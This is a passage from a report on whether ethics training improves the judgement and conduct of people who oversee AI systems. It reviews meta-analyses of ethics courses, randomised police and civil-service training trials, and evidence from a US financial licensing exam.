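| Minab strike | Lacking | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
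| Uber test car | Present | Lacking | Present | Unclear | Partly lacking |
| Polish job centres | Partly lacking | Lacking | Often lacking | Lacking | Unclear |

Somebody else could fill it in differently, since investigators assign causes after they know the outcome. A draft memo that looks damning in 2023 was one of many documents on a busy official's desk in 2015. Even two official inquiries into Robodebt, with access to much of the same evidence, disagreed about intentions. The Royal Commission referred Morrison partly because he might have suspected a legal problem and kept quiet. The anti-corruption commission decided that none of the evidence came close to showing this.

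Case reports are also a skewed sample. There is no public inquiry when an approver quietly sends a bad system back for repairs, and the public hears about a refusal like OpenAI's only when a newspaper finds out or the company sees some advantage in disclosing it. Suppose investigators found that in 15 of 20 disasters the overseers had never taken an ethics course. This would not be evidence that courses help if three quarters of all overseers have never taken one, because we would then expect the same result if the courses made no difference.

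No one knows what trained overseers would have done in the same position. The Robodebt lawyers are the closest case, since they had at least studied professional ethics, but there is no untrained group of lawyers to compare them with. Employers could make future cases more useful by recording refusals and near misses as well as disasters, along with what training each overseer had received and when.

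## Meta-analyses of ethics courses in science and business

For decades, teachers of science and business ethics have tested people before and after a course, or compared them with people who haven't taken it, which investigators of past failures can't do. Several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. The participants were students, researchers and employees, not overseers of AI systems, and they mostly answered written questions. But these studies provide far more evidence than the pilot studies of AI ethics courses.

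### The pooled results, 2009 to 2022

Overlapping groups of psychologists published the first two of these meta-analyses in 2009. One combined 26 evaluations of science ethics courses and found a modest benefit overall. The other, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* by Waples, Antes and colleagues, combined 38 effect sizes from 25 studies. The 6,791 participants included car salespeople and law-enforcement trainees as well as students. Waples and colleagues concluded that the business courses had minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness.

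The business result was poor even though the method made the courses look slightly more effective. An imprecise test makes the difference between groups look smaller, so Waples and colleagues corrected for this where they could by dividing each effect by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.76, an effect of 0.30 becomes 0.34.

Three more meta-analyses followed in 2017. An update on the sciences covered 66 studies and 10,069 participants. Gains were much larger in knowledge (an effect size of 0.78) than in moral reasoning (0.39) or moral judgement (0.25). In the business update, focused, professional workshops did especially well, but many of the measures in use had considerable problems.

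In the remaining 2017 review, researchers sorted 330 programmes into eight types by content and teaching method. Among the types with published figures, training in professional decision processes had the largest effect (*d* = 0.50). The effect was 0.46 for training in the compliance rules of a particular field, 0.37 for training in following norms, and 0.31 for general discussion, as mentioned earlier. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained in decision processes would outscore about 69% of untrained people, and the average person from a discussion course about 62%.

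The most detailed breakdown comes from a 2022 meta-analysis of research integrity courses, which cover topics such as authorship, data and the treatment of research subjects. A European team combined 75 effect sizes from 30 studies and excluded studies that relied on subjective measures. The overall average effect size was 0.52.

These six meta-analyses share many studies, so they are not six independent confirmations. Thirteen of the 30 research-integrity studies also appear in the 2017 science review, and 11 of the 25 studies that Waples and colleagues used are also in the bibliography of the 2017 business review.

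The gap between science and business may be due more to the tests than to the teaching. It is easier to teach people a new rule than to change their opinion of their colleagues, and the largest gains in the 2017 science review were in knowledge. Waples and colleagues had no category for knowledge. Their categories covered moral reasoning, ethical judgement, awareness, predicted actions, and perceptions of one's own and other people's ethics.

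### Results by outcome

The research-integrity review separates five kinds of outcome. Its effect sizes are a version of *d* with a small downward correction for studies with few participants.

| Outcome | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Effect sizes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.79) | 28 | 1,086 |
| Judgement about dilemmas | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.56) | 23 | 803 |
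| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 (0.20 to 0.64) | 13 | 407 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 6 | 184 |
| "Behaviour" | 0.69 (0.36 to 1.03) | 5 | 121 |

The last row of the table is weak evidence about conduct, although its result looks the most encouraging. Only 5 of the 75 effect sizes fall under behaviour, with an average of about 24 participants each. The category also includes planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence in their own ability to act. The reviewers even count careless answering of a questionnaire as behaviour, which they take as a sign that someone doesn't value science. So at most five effect sizes, and probably fewer, measure conduct in the sense used here.

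The business evidence has the same problem. Waples and colleagues use "ethical behaviour" to mean selecting the ethical action in a written exercise, which is a stated intention in the terms used earlier.

The figure for noticing problems matters most for supervising AI agents, but it is hard to interpret. Some of these tests ask people to find the ethical issue in a scenario or to rate how acceptable a practice is. If every scenario contains a problem, people may score higher after training only because they object more readily.

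The knowledge also may not last long. A 2016 review by Marušić and colleagues found "minimal (or short-lived) effects" on knowledge of research integrity, which seems to contradict the average of 0.64. Both results could be right if people learn the rules for the test and then forget them. Most evaluations can't show whether this happens, because researchers tend to test people only shortly before and after the course.

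### What the tests ask

James Rest's Defining Issues Test measures how people justify moral judgements. In one of its dilemmas, a poor man with a starving family considers stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it. Participants say what he should do, then rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. Some considerations concern personal ties, such as whether a loving father would steal for his children. Others concern existing law, or general principles for sharing food in a famine.

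The main score depends on how highly participants rank the principled considerations. A principled consideration earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth. Someone who puts principled considerations first and third in all five dilemmas gets 30 points out of 50, for a score of 60. Participants' verdicts on the theft don't count, so two people can disagree about what the man should do and still get the same score.

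Written-case tests are closer to oversight because they use problems from the participant's own work and score the choice itself. In one item for researchers, paraphrased here, the participant is reviewing a good manuscript for a journal and realises that it contains a new idea relevant to a paper they are writing. They then choose the most appropriate of four actions. A version for overseers could describe a request from an AI agent that, if approved, would help to meet a deadline but expose patient data.

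Even a good written case identifies the problem, provides the relevant facts and lists the possible responses, all of which are part of an overseer's work. A high score shows that she can recognise the right answer with this help. That is worth knowing, since someone who can't do so in quiet test conditions is unlikely to do so at work.

Researchers have done little to find out whether people with high scores behave better. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviews 162 articles, most of which evaluated research-integrity courses. In 69% of the articles, the researchers used tests they didn't describe as validated, meaning checked to see if they measure what they should.

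Van Loon and colleagues identified 15 tests about research practice with at least some supporting evidence, usually that a person's answers to similar questions agree. No one had reported giving any of these tests to the same people twice to see whether their scores were stable, or comparing scores with a related outcome, such as whether people who know the rules of citation also cite correctly. Only two of the tests ask about behaviour, and they rely on what people report about themselves or their colleagues.

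More is known about moral judgement in general, which correlates weakly with behaviour (about 0.35, as described earlier). The average effect of research-integrity courses, after a correction for missing studies, was 0.33 standard deviations. If a course improved judgement by that much, and the link between judgement and behaviour were entirely causal, conduct would improve by about 0.12 standard deviations. In the simulated log used earlier, the average trained overseer would stop about half a harmful action more out of 20. A trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

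That is a rough guess. It could be too low, because a test that uses cases from someone's own job may predict conduct in that job better than a dilemma about famine does. It could also be too high, because people who reason well about ethics may behave better for other reasons, such as a conscientious upbringing.

### Features of the more successful courses

The clearest difference between strong and weak research-integrity courses was whether they made students imagine dealing with a problem themselves. The reviewers called a course "deliberative" if students discussed what would be right in a concrete case, and "practical" if it also covered the emotional and psychological side of handling it. "Theoretical" courses gave students no practical problems.

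| Type of course | Effect on knowledge | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 | Too few studies |
| Deliberative | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Practical | 1.01 | 0.63 |

The confidence interval for the deliberative courses' effect on judgement includes zero. Yet in a survey of 99 people who taught research integrity in Europe, half considered case discussion the best approach. Practical courses used a range of methods, including role play, interactive stories and personal assessment with coaching. An equivalent exercise for an overseer would be to refuse an agent's request while a colleague plays an impatient manager.

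This finding calls for caution for two reasons. Nobody randomly assigned courses to be practical or deliberative, so the practical ones may have had better teachers or easier tests. The reviewers also chose their statistical models from hundreds they had tried. Their best model for judgement explains 98% of the variation between studies, but with only 23 effect sizes and so many models to choose from, a close fit isn't surprising. They say that they favoured simple models and used a stricter test of significance, and that the advantage of practical courses remained when they removed individual studies. They describe their other findings as less robust.

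Courses that had students apply ethical guidelines showed larger gains in knowledge than courses that only mentioned them (0.81 against 0.43), but there was no sign that guidelines improved judgement. The reviewers suggest that people may resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or may stop thinking once they have a rule to follow. They recommend teaching codes of conduct separately from judgement. For example, a company could give overseers a short lesson on which actions need a second approval and cover hard cases in a separate session.

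Evidence on course length is mixed. In the 2017 science review, courses of less than 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61, while those of 16 hours or more averaged 0.39. The gap may arise because short courses more often teach and test facts, which people learn quickly, while long ones aim at judgement. When the research-integrity team analysed knowledge and judgement separately, length made no significant difference to either. When they pooled all the outcomes, courses of under 5 hours did somewhat worse than longer ones.

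Reviewers disagree about several other features:

- In the 2009 science review, separate seminars did better than ethics lessons within other courses. But when researchers compared the two formats directly, separate courses had no advantage.
- Earlier reviewers advised against mixing students from different fields. The research-integrity team found no such disadvantage, which is reassuring for approval panels that include both lawyers and engineers.
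- Earlier reviewers also favoured repeated practice. In the research-integrity studies, courses with many cases did no better than courses with few, perhaps because they covered each case superficially.

The research-integrity team also found that people gained less knowledge from compulsory courses than from voluntary ones. Volunteers are probably keener, so an employer that requires every overseer to attend should expect smaller gains than those in studies of volunteers.

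People scored worse on written cases after some research ethics courses, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that a particular course is harmless.

### Doubts about the averages

Many of the effect sizes come from tests before and after a course with no comparison group. The research-integrity team found signs that such studies overstate gains, especially in knowledge. Study design made no significant difference to the results when the team examined it on its own, but a meta-analysis of a few dozen small studies could easily miss such a difference.

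Tests that closely match the teaching are a more serious problem. If a teacher shows students how to list the consequences of a decision and then gives marks for listing consequences, scores will rise even if no one decides better. In the 2017 science review, effects were larger on tests made for a particular course than on ready-made ones. In the research-integrity studies, no course produced a significant gain on the Defining Issues Test, though some produced large gains on other measures.

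Waples and colleagues argue that real gains will go undetected if a test doesn't measure what a course set out to teach. This is a fair point about the Defining Issues Test, since general moral reasoning develops slowly and a few hours on authorship disputes aren't meant to change it. The research-integrity team likewise suggests examining general and research-specific judgement separately. But an employer needs overseers to handle requests that the teacher didn't foresee, so a test that differs from the course material is more informative for that purpose, even if the gains look smaller.

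The averages could also be too high if studies that found little or no benefit went unpublished. Without this bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. When too few fall on the low side, reviewers can estimate how many are missing and add estimated results for them. The research-integrity team did this and estimated that three studies were missing for judgement and none for the other outcomes. Adding the three lowered the average for judgement from 0.41 to 0.33. Unpublished studies in the team's sample had nearly the same average effect as peer-reviewed ones (0.50 against 0.55).

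This reply is reasonable, but published studies can also omit results. One research team in the sample gave students the Defining Issues Test and another test, found no significant effect on the Defining Issues Test, and reported no statistics for it. The reviewers could use only the other result, and they acknowledge that including both would have lowered that study's effect on judgement.

Some of the people who assess ethics courses also design them. Michael Mumford, Shane Connelly and colleagues developed a course on strategies for making sense of ethical problems and tested it on 59 doctoral students (*A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*). Mumford and Connelly also co-wrote five of the six meta-analyses, and the 2017 science review includes their course. The course sounds much like the "professional decision processes" that did best in the review of 330 programmes.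 According to van Loon and colleagues, 13 of the articles they examined used a test of ethical decisions from the same group.

None of this shows that the reviewers were unfair. Mumford and Connelly co-authored the review that found business courses achieved very little. For that review, three psychologists coded the studies after about 20 hours of training, and the team searched for unpublished dissertations. The European team, which had no part in the other five meta-analyses, registered its hypotheses in advance and reported that many of them had failed. Its average for judgement was no lower than the 2017 science review's averages for moral judgement and moral reasoning.

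In the 2009 meta-analysis of science ethics courses, courses did better when the researchers who evaluated them also taught them. These researchers may have been unusually expert, or they may have taught with their own test in mind. An employer could check for the second problem in its own course by having someone else write the test, using cases the teacher hasn't seen.

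## Randomised trials that measured conduct after training

A good score on a written case doesn't show what someone will do at work. A few research teams have assigned training at random and then recorded how often police officers used force, how they treated the public, or what students bought for lunch. Nobody in these trials oversaw an AI system, and several of the courses weren't about ethics. But the trials are the best evidence on whether a few days of training can change what people do.

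### Ethics training for traffic police in Ghana

The trial closest to this report's question is *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025), which studied traffic police in and around Accra, the capital of Ghana. This was a hard setting for ethics training. About 60% of Ghanaians think that most or all police officers are corrupt. Drivers who commit a traffic offence have to appear in court even to pay a fine, so an officer can offer to let them go in exchange for a bribe.

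The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for the training. They randomised whole districts because traffic officers work in small teams. Only officers without road duty during the two weeks of the course could attend, about half of those in the chosen districts.

Each officer attended two full days of training, a week apart, in April and May 2019. Bruno Schettini, a former Brazilian police inspector on the research team, taught it. On the first day, officers talked about why they had joined the police and what kind of officer they had hoped to become, then compared that with the average officer today. They also discussed how to handle four situations. In one, an officer is thinking of searching a car for drugs when the influential driver phones the officer's supervisor, who tells the officer to let him go.

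The second day aimed to build a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Officers watched a documentary about Brazilian highway police who had turned against corruption, wrote down a goal to carry in their wallets, and made up a group dance modelled on the Māori haka. For six months afterwards, Schettini sent roughly monthly reminders to the officers' WhatsApp groups. In December 2019 the police gave each trained officer a certificate and a lapel pin at a ceremony.

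This ethics training included little about rules and no moral theory. In Rest's terms, it was mostly about motivation, which ethics courses usually neglect. The scenario with the influential driver is reasonably close to what an approver faces when a senior manager wants a system launched.

About 20 months after the course, the researchers surveyed 412 officers by phone and ended each call with a game. The officer tossed a coin four times in private and reported the number of tails, earning 10 cedis for each, when an hour's police work paid about 12 cedis. Because nobody could check the answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a particular officer lied, only whether a group reported more tails than expected by chance. If everyone were honest, about 5 officers in 16 would report three or four tails.

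| Group | Reported three or four tails | Reported exactly three |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone were honest | 31% | 25% |
| Districts without training | 61% | 46% |
| Districts chosen for training, all officers | about 50% | about 38% |
| Officers who took the course | about 44% | about 35% |

The figures in the last two rows are adjusted for differences in officers' backgrounds. Taken at face value, the last row means two days of training removed more than half of the excess over chance, and the effect lasted 20 months. Untrained officers in the chosen districts cheated about as much as officers elsewhere, so the effect doesn't seem to have spread to colleagues.

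The result is weaker than it looks. Only the comparison between whole districts is properly random, and none of its differences is significant at the 5% level in the main analysis, though they are when the researchers add officers from the large central district to the untrained group. The comparison with trained officers is reliable only if the duty roster freed people more or less at random, and those it freed were slightly younger and more junior than their colleagues. The average number of tails reported was 2.55 in the untrained districts. It was 0.08 lower in the chosen districts and 0.16 lower among trained officers, but neither difference was significant. Reporting exactly three tails is also an odd measure of dishonesty, since reporting four pays more.

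Still, the game has some value as a measure of conduct. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which cheating in such games predicted absenteeism among Indian health workers and fare-dodging in France. But the game can't measure whether people recognise harm, because an officer who falsely reports tails knows how the coin landed. An overseer who approves a harmful request often doesn't know that it is harmful.

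In the survey, trained officers gave better answers about police values (by 0.27 standard deviations) and about relations with the public (by 0.24). I would expect anyone who remembered the course to do somewhat better, because one of the questions on values was whether officers saw themselves as service providers, a theme of the course.

The survey found no robust effect on whether officers reported misconduct by colleagues or monitored their subordinates. This matters for AI oversight because an overseer's job is largely to object to what someone or something else is doing. A course could make people more honest without making them more willing to intervene.

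### What happened on the road

The researchers had planned to observe officers from minibuses, but the pandemic prevented it. Instead they analysed monthly police records of cases, convictions and fines, which was not in their original plan. They could use the records from only 17 districts, 4 of them untrained, because the police often combined figures from trained and untrained districts.

Before the course, officers in the untrained districts filed an average of 0.19 cases each per month. In the three months after it, the course appears to have added 0.26 cases per officer per month. In a district with 20 officers, that would raise the monthly total from about 4 cases to about 9. Convictions rose by nearly as much (0.24 per officer), so most of the extra cases seem to have ended in conviction. If officers had simply become more suspicious of every driver, more of the cases should have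 failed in court.

After three months the effect on cases and convictions was no longer significant, though fines stayed higher for up to six months. There was some sign of a second rise early in 2020, after the award ceremony. The first rise could reflect harder work as well as fewer bribes. With only four untrained districts, a local crackdown in one of them could also distort the comparison.

Harris and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the effect faded. Officers may have needed reminders, since the WhatsApp groups were busiest in the first three months. Drivers may have started to behave better everywhere, though the researchers consider this less likely because enforcement remained rare. Officers who tried to work honestly may also have met resistance from colleagues and superiors.

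There is some evidence of resistance. Between the first survey, in October 2018, and the last, in December 2020, every junior officer surveyed in the untrained districts was promoted. Junior officers in the districts chosen for training were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted. There was no such gap among senior officers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because officers reported their own ranks, only about a third of them were junior, and the period began six months before the course, so some promotions may have come before it. If the training did cause the gap, it held back the officers whose attitudes changed most. An employer who sends junior AI supervisors on an ethics course without changing their managers' targets could hurt their promotion prospects in the same way.

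### Training officers to reconsider a situation

The clearest change in conduct came from a course that wasn't about ethics. In *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023), Dube, MacArthur and Shah randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago police officers to the course. They theorised that officers make some bad decisions because they settle too quickly on one reading of a situation. For example, a teenager throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The officer assumes he is guilty of something worse than littering, chases him and arrests him for obstruction, when the teenager may only have been frightened.

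The course took 16 hours, in four sessions that were usually several weeks apart, with about four officers to each trainer. Officers first learned to notice their own stress and practised breathing exercises while listening to difficult radio calls. Then they studied "thinking traps", such as assuming that a rude person is trying to provoke them, or looking only for evidence that supports a first guess. In one exercise they described an encounter as a camera would have recorded it, so they could say that a man turned away but not that he was disrespectful.

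Officers also went through about 12 simulator exercises, in which they talked to life-sized people on a screen and could use adapted weapons. About 60% of the scenes were threatening, so officers couldn't do well by assuming that everyone was harmless. After each scene, trainers asked officers what they had thought was happening, what evidence they had, and what else it could have been. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which helped design the course, says on its page *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)* that trainers did not tell officers what to do in specific incidents. Most police training, by comparison, consists of lectures over a day or two.

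Over the next four months, officers in the comparison group used non-lethal force 38 times a month per 1,000 officers. The rate was 23% lower among officers assigned to the course. They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, which are arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct where the officer could have settled the matter another way. The comparison group made 37 of these a month per 1,000 officers. Across the whole trained group, the differences amount to about 38 fewer uses of force and 36 fewer arrests in four months. The comparison group spent the same required hours on other police courses, so classroom time alone doesn't explain the results.

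An index of officers' other activity, including traffic stops and gun recoveries, didn't fall, which suggests they didn't achieve this by avoiding risky situations. They also took about half as many days off for injuries. Dube and colleagues estimate that the reduction in injury days alone saved more than the course's cost of a little over $800 per officer.

The course may have both raised officers' threshold for acting and improved their ability to tell when to act, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. Shown ambiguous photographs, trained officers were less likely to conclude that someone was committing a crime, which could be a change of threshold. But they also remembered more details that contradicted their conclusion. In a simulator test, they were more likely than other officers to shoot at people who posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to shoot at those who didn't.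 A change of threshold alone wouldn't produce that pattern, although trained officers had also had more practice in the simulator.

The effects seem to have weakened with time. Over a full year, uses of force were 12% lower and discretionary arrests 18% lower, but Dube and colleagues can't say exactly when the weakening began. They also found no significant change in complaints against officers. They were evaluating a course they had designed, though they specified their main outcomes in advance and took them from police records.

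Chicago's police officers and people who supervise AI agents both have incomplete information and little time, and their first impressions are usually good enough. But they tend to make opposite mistakes. The officers learned to hold back when something looked dangerous, while an agent's supervisor more often needs to step in when everything looks normal. The question at the centre of the course, "What else could I be missing?", would suit a supervisor who is about to approve the upload of "contacts_v2". It is unclear whether practice would make her ask it during routine work, without the stress that gives a police officer reason to pay attention.

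### Courses in fairness and bias

Procedural justice training, which teaches officers to treat people fairly while making a decision, is closer to ethics. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, Santini and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a three-day course with 1,854 officers in Mexico City. Trainers taught the officers to let people have their say, stay neutral, show respect and explain their decisions. In a pilot, officers wouldn't listen until they had aired their own grievances about the public, so the trainers set aside the first third of the course for this.

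The researchers measured conduct in a way worth copying. Between 3 and 12 months after the course, actors approached officers in the street and asked for help, while hidden devices recorded what followed. The actors either complained about a man photographing cars and houses or accused a transgender woman of indecent exposure. The officers didn't know it was a test, and the actors didn't know who had taken the course.

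Trained officers treated people somewhat better, with an effect size of 0.21, meaning the average trained officer did better than about 58% of untrained ones. They were also less likely to interrupt, mock or intimidate people (*d* = 0.25). Training had a larger effect on their survey answers (0.38), which fits the general pattern that attitudes change more easily than conduct.

In sectors with more crime, officers' answers improved but their treatment of the actors did not. Canales and colleagues suggest that fair treatment takes time and mental effort, which officers in those sectors may lack. The test also left out places too dangerous for actors, so the average for the whole city may be lower than 0.21. Ethics training might likewise improve an AI overseer's opinions but not their habits if they have a hundred requests to get through.

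Courteous treatment matters less in AI oversight than in policing, since curtness toward an AI agent doesn't offend anyone. It matters more when the overseer deals with people, as a bank employee does when hearing a customer's objection to an automated refusal. But the method would work for any overseer, with planted requests in place of the actors.

Courses on implicit bias, meaning prejudice that people aren't aware of, have a worse record. Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs*, studied 3,764 participants in a day-long course for American police. Immediately afterwards, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to address it. They still knew more at least a month later, but the course didn't produce a lasting increase in their concern or their use of the strategies it taught.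 Comparisons with people's own earlier answers usually exaggerate a course's effect, which makes the limited lasting change more notable.

Dube and colleagues also cite Worden and colleagues' (2020) evaluation of New York's police training when they describe such courses as apparently ineffective. Their own course had no module on racial bias, yet total arrests of Black people fell by 11%, with no significant change for anyone else. They suggest it may be easier to stop a bias from affecting a decision than to remove the bias. If so, a recruiter who reviews an AI's shortlist might gain more from a habit of looking for other explanations of a low score than from a lecture on prejudice.

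*Effects of Recruit Training on Police Attitudes Towards Diversity* (Platz, Sargeant and Strang, 2017) reports a trial in Queensland, Australia, in which about half of 260 police recruits took a values course that included a talk by a Holocaust survivor. The recruits who took it were no more supportive of diversity afterwards than before. But support fell among the others during their ordinary training, so the course seems to have prevented a decline. Without a comparison group, the course would have appeared to have no effect. The researchers measured only attitudes, and only for six weeks after the course.

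### Altruism and eating meat

Senior officials who approve AI systems have more in common with policymakers than with police officers, because they work from documents and their decisions affect people they will never meet. *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) randomly assigned junior deputy ministers in Pakistan, who are civil servants, to training in different schools of thought. The version that taught them that empathy is useful raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations, and they visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often.

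The trained officials also gave twice as much blood, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a sign that the officials had become better at taking another person's perspective. Giving in this way is also more useful than general generosity, because the officials helped when their help was particularly needed.

An earlier draft, *Training Effective Altruism*, describes month-long training and follows the officials' policymaking a year later. According to NES, the economics school where Mehmood is a professor, trained officials were twice as likely to choose social policies. That would be the most relevant result in any of these trials, since it concerns official decisions on paper. However, it comes from accounts of a draft, and the 2024 version gives more prominence to the donations and volunteering. A more altruistic decision is also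 not always a better one. An approver who cares about patients might approve a faulty diagnostic system because she wants them to have it sooner.

The other trials of moral teaching looked at students' food purchases. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

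UC Riverside (2020) reported that meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In the meat group, 43% called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, a report on an early presentation of the study, adds that meat purchases showed no sign of a rebound in the two months of records.

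This is impressive for such a short class, especially because the comparison group also discussed ethics. The result doesn't seem to be due to chance. The researchers ran a similar study with 730 students, half of whom also watched footage of factory farms, and their purchases shifted too, according to Faunalytics, which summarises research for animal advocates.

A lesson need not be about ethics to change conduct. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* describes a randomised study in which students chose more plant-based meals after a 50-minute lecture on how meat harms health and the environment.

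Choosing lunch is also an easy test of whether ethics training changes conduct. The researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it are unsettled and so easier to change. A student can see which dish contains meat, can choose another at the same counter, and needs nobody's permission to do so. An overseer of an AI system may have none of these advantages. The closest parallel would be a supervisor who recognises a privacy violation and has the authority to refuse it, but had never thought of it as wrong before the training.

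### Content, duration and support at work

| Trial | What people learned | Change in conduct | How long it lasted | Support at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, traffic police | Pride in honest police work | More cases and convictions; less cheating in a coin game | About 3 months on the road; 20 months in the game | An award, but fewer promotions for junior officers |
| Chicago, police | To look for other explanations | 23% fewer uses of force and discretionary arrests | Clear for 4 months, weaker over a year | The department made the course compulsory |
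| Mexico City, police | Fair treatment of the public | Better treatment of actors (*d* = 0.21) | Present 3 to 12 months later | Managers took the course too |
| Pakistan, civil servants | The usefulness of empathy | More volunteering and, on specific request, blood donation | Up to a year, in an early draft | Unclear |
| California, students | Arguments about eating meat | Meat purchases down from 52% to 45% | At least 2 months | No employer involved |

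The table doesn't show that Chicago's course was better than Ghana's, because success meant more enforcement in Ghana and less in Chicago. Nobody has tried Chicago's exercises on officers who take bribes. The exercises would probably do little good there, because such officers already understand the situation. Likewise, pride in honest work wouldn't help an officer tell a phone from a gun. AI overseers who approve harmful requests because they fail to recognise them need something like the Chicago course, with practice on realistic cases and a discussion after each one. Overseers who recognise the harm but give in to pressure would learn more from Ghana's course.

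The comparison groups also differ. Officers in Chicago and students in California were compared with people who received other teaching, so the content of the course probably mattered. In Ghana and Mexico City, the comparison groups mostly carried on with their ordinary work, so some of the benefit may have come from being singled out for attention and, in Ghana, from receiving a certificate and a letter of commendation from the head of the police.

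The Ghana and Chicago teams both recommend refresher training, which seems sensible given how the effects weakened, but neither team tested it. In Ghana, the WhatsApp messages and the award ceremony included all the trained officers, so nobody knows how quickly the effect would have faded without them.

The effect of support at work is even harder to judge, because no team assigned it at random. The Mexico City researchers came closest, because they trained managers in small groups as the managers' schedules allowed, and some officers answered the follow-up survey before their managers had taken the course. Attitudes improved more among officers whose managers had already taken it, but the estimate of the difference was imprecise. Every manager had been trained by the time the actors went out, so the same comparison could not be made for officers' conduct.

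Colleagues may influence the effect of training as much as managers do. Harris and colleagues mention an experiment with Ukrainian law students in which integrity training made them less willing to help with bribes in a game, but only if they knew that most of their peers had taken it. An employer could test this among people who supervise AI systems at little extra cost, by training whole teams in some offices and only a few individuals in others, then counting how many planted requests each group refused.

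## Licensing exams, oaths and the conduct of trained professionals

The trials described so far followed people for less than two years. Regulators keep much longer records on licensed professionals, including who cheated a client and who lost a licence. These records contain only misconduct that somebody noticed and reported, and much of it is deliberate, whereas most oversight errors probably are not. Still, unlike quizzes, the records show what people did over whole careers.

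A credential might reduce misconduct by *teaching*, if people behave better because of what they learned for the exam. It might work by *screening*, if the exam keeps out people who would have behaved badly, without changing anyone. Or it might give holders *something to lose*, because a person who needs a licence to earn a living has a reason not to risk it. This last effect would be much the same whatever the exam covered.

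Sending existing overseers on a course makes sense only if the course teaches them something. Screening could help an employer choose whom to hire. Losing one of the AI governance certificates described earlier would do the holder little harm, since no law described here requires one for the job.

### The exam for investment advisers

The best evidence that an exam's content matters comes from American finance. Many people who sell investments there take an exam called the Series 66 so they can also give investment advice. On 1 January 2010, the state regulators who design it moved 30 of its 100 questions from rules and ethics to technical subjects, such as how to value a bond.

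Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter's *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) used this change to compare advisers who had passed one version with those who had passed the other. According to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release from Sutherland's business school, the data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. The researchers took their misconduct records mainly from BrokerCheck, a public database. They counted events including customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals, bankruptcy filings and criminal proceedings, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas.

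Some firms tolerate much more misconduct than others, so the researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

A quarter of a small number is a small number. In *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (2020), Sutherland writes that about 8% of representatives and advisers have some misconduct on their records, from failing to explain a risk to outright theft. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, count only serious misconduct and find it in the histories of about one adviser in fifteen. If 80 of every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam ended up with a record, a reduction of a quarter would bring that to 60. On this rough calculation,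 50 people would have to take the older exam to keep one record clean. (The 8% describes people at all stages of their careers, including many who never took the Series 66.)

The effect is much smaller than "ethics can be taught" might suggest, but changing the exam questions could still be worthwhile, because it costs very little and a dishonest adviser can ruin a family.

### Teaching, screening or something else

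Both versions of the exam led to the same licence, so advisers in both groups had the same thing to lose. That leaves teaching and screening as the main explanations, unless the groups differed for reasons unrelated to the exam.

Screening is plausible because the change let candidates pass while knowing far less about the rules. The pass mark also rose, as Hill (2010) notes in *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations*. If a candidate gets every technical question right, the last row of the table follows from the other three.

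| | Before 2010 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on rules and ethics | 80 | 50 |
| Technical questions | 20 | 50 |
| Pass mark | 71% | 75% |
| Fewest correct answers on rules and ethics that could earn a pass | 51 of 80 | 25 of 50 |

Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection into the qualification does not fully explain the result. Differences among advisers partly support this. The least experienced advisers responded most to the exam's content, while those with several years in the industry or a history of misconduct responded little or not at all. I would expect teaching to affect newcomers most, because they are still learning what is normal, but it is less obvious why screening would work only on them.

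An adviser might break fewer rules simply because she knows more of them, so Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which everyone knows are wrong. Advisers who had passed the older exam committed fewer of these too. The researchers take this as a sign that the exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, as well as what they knew.

That interpretation may be right, but knowing the rules could also deter a dishonest person. Someone who has spent weeks studying how regulators inspect accounts and punish offenders may think she is more likely to be caught. Sutherland himself told MIT Sloan that ethics training can work by making people value their reputation more, as well as by making misconduct feel worse.

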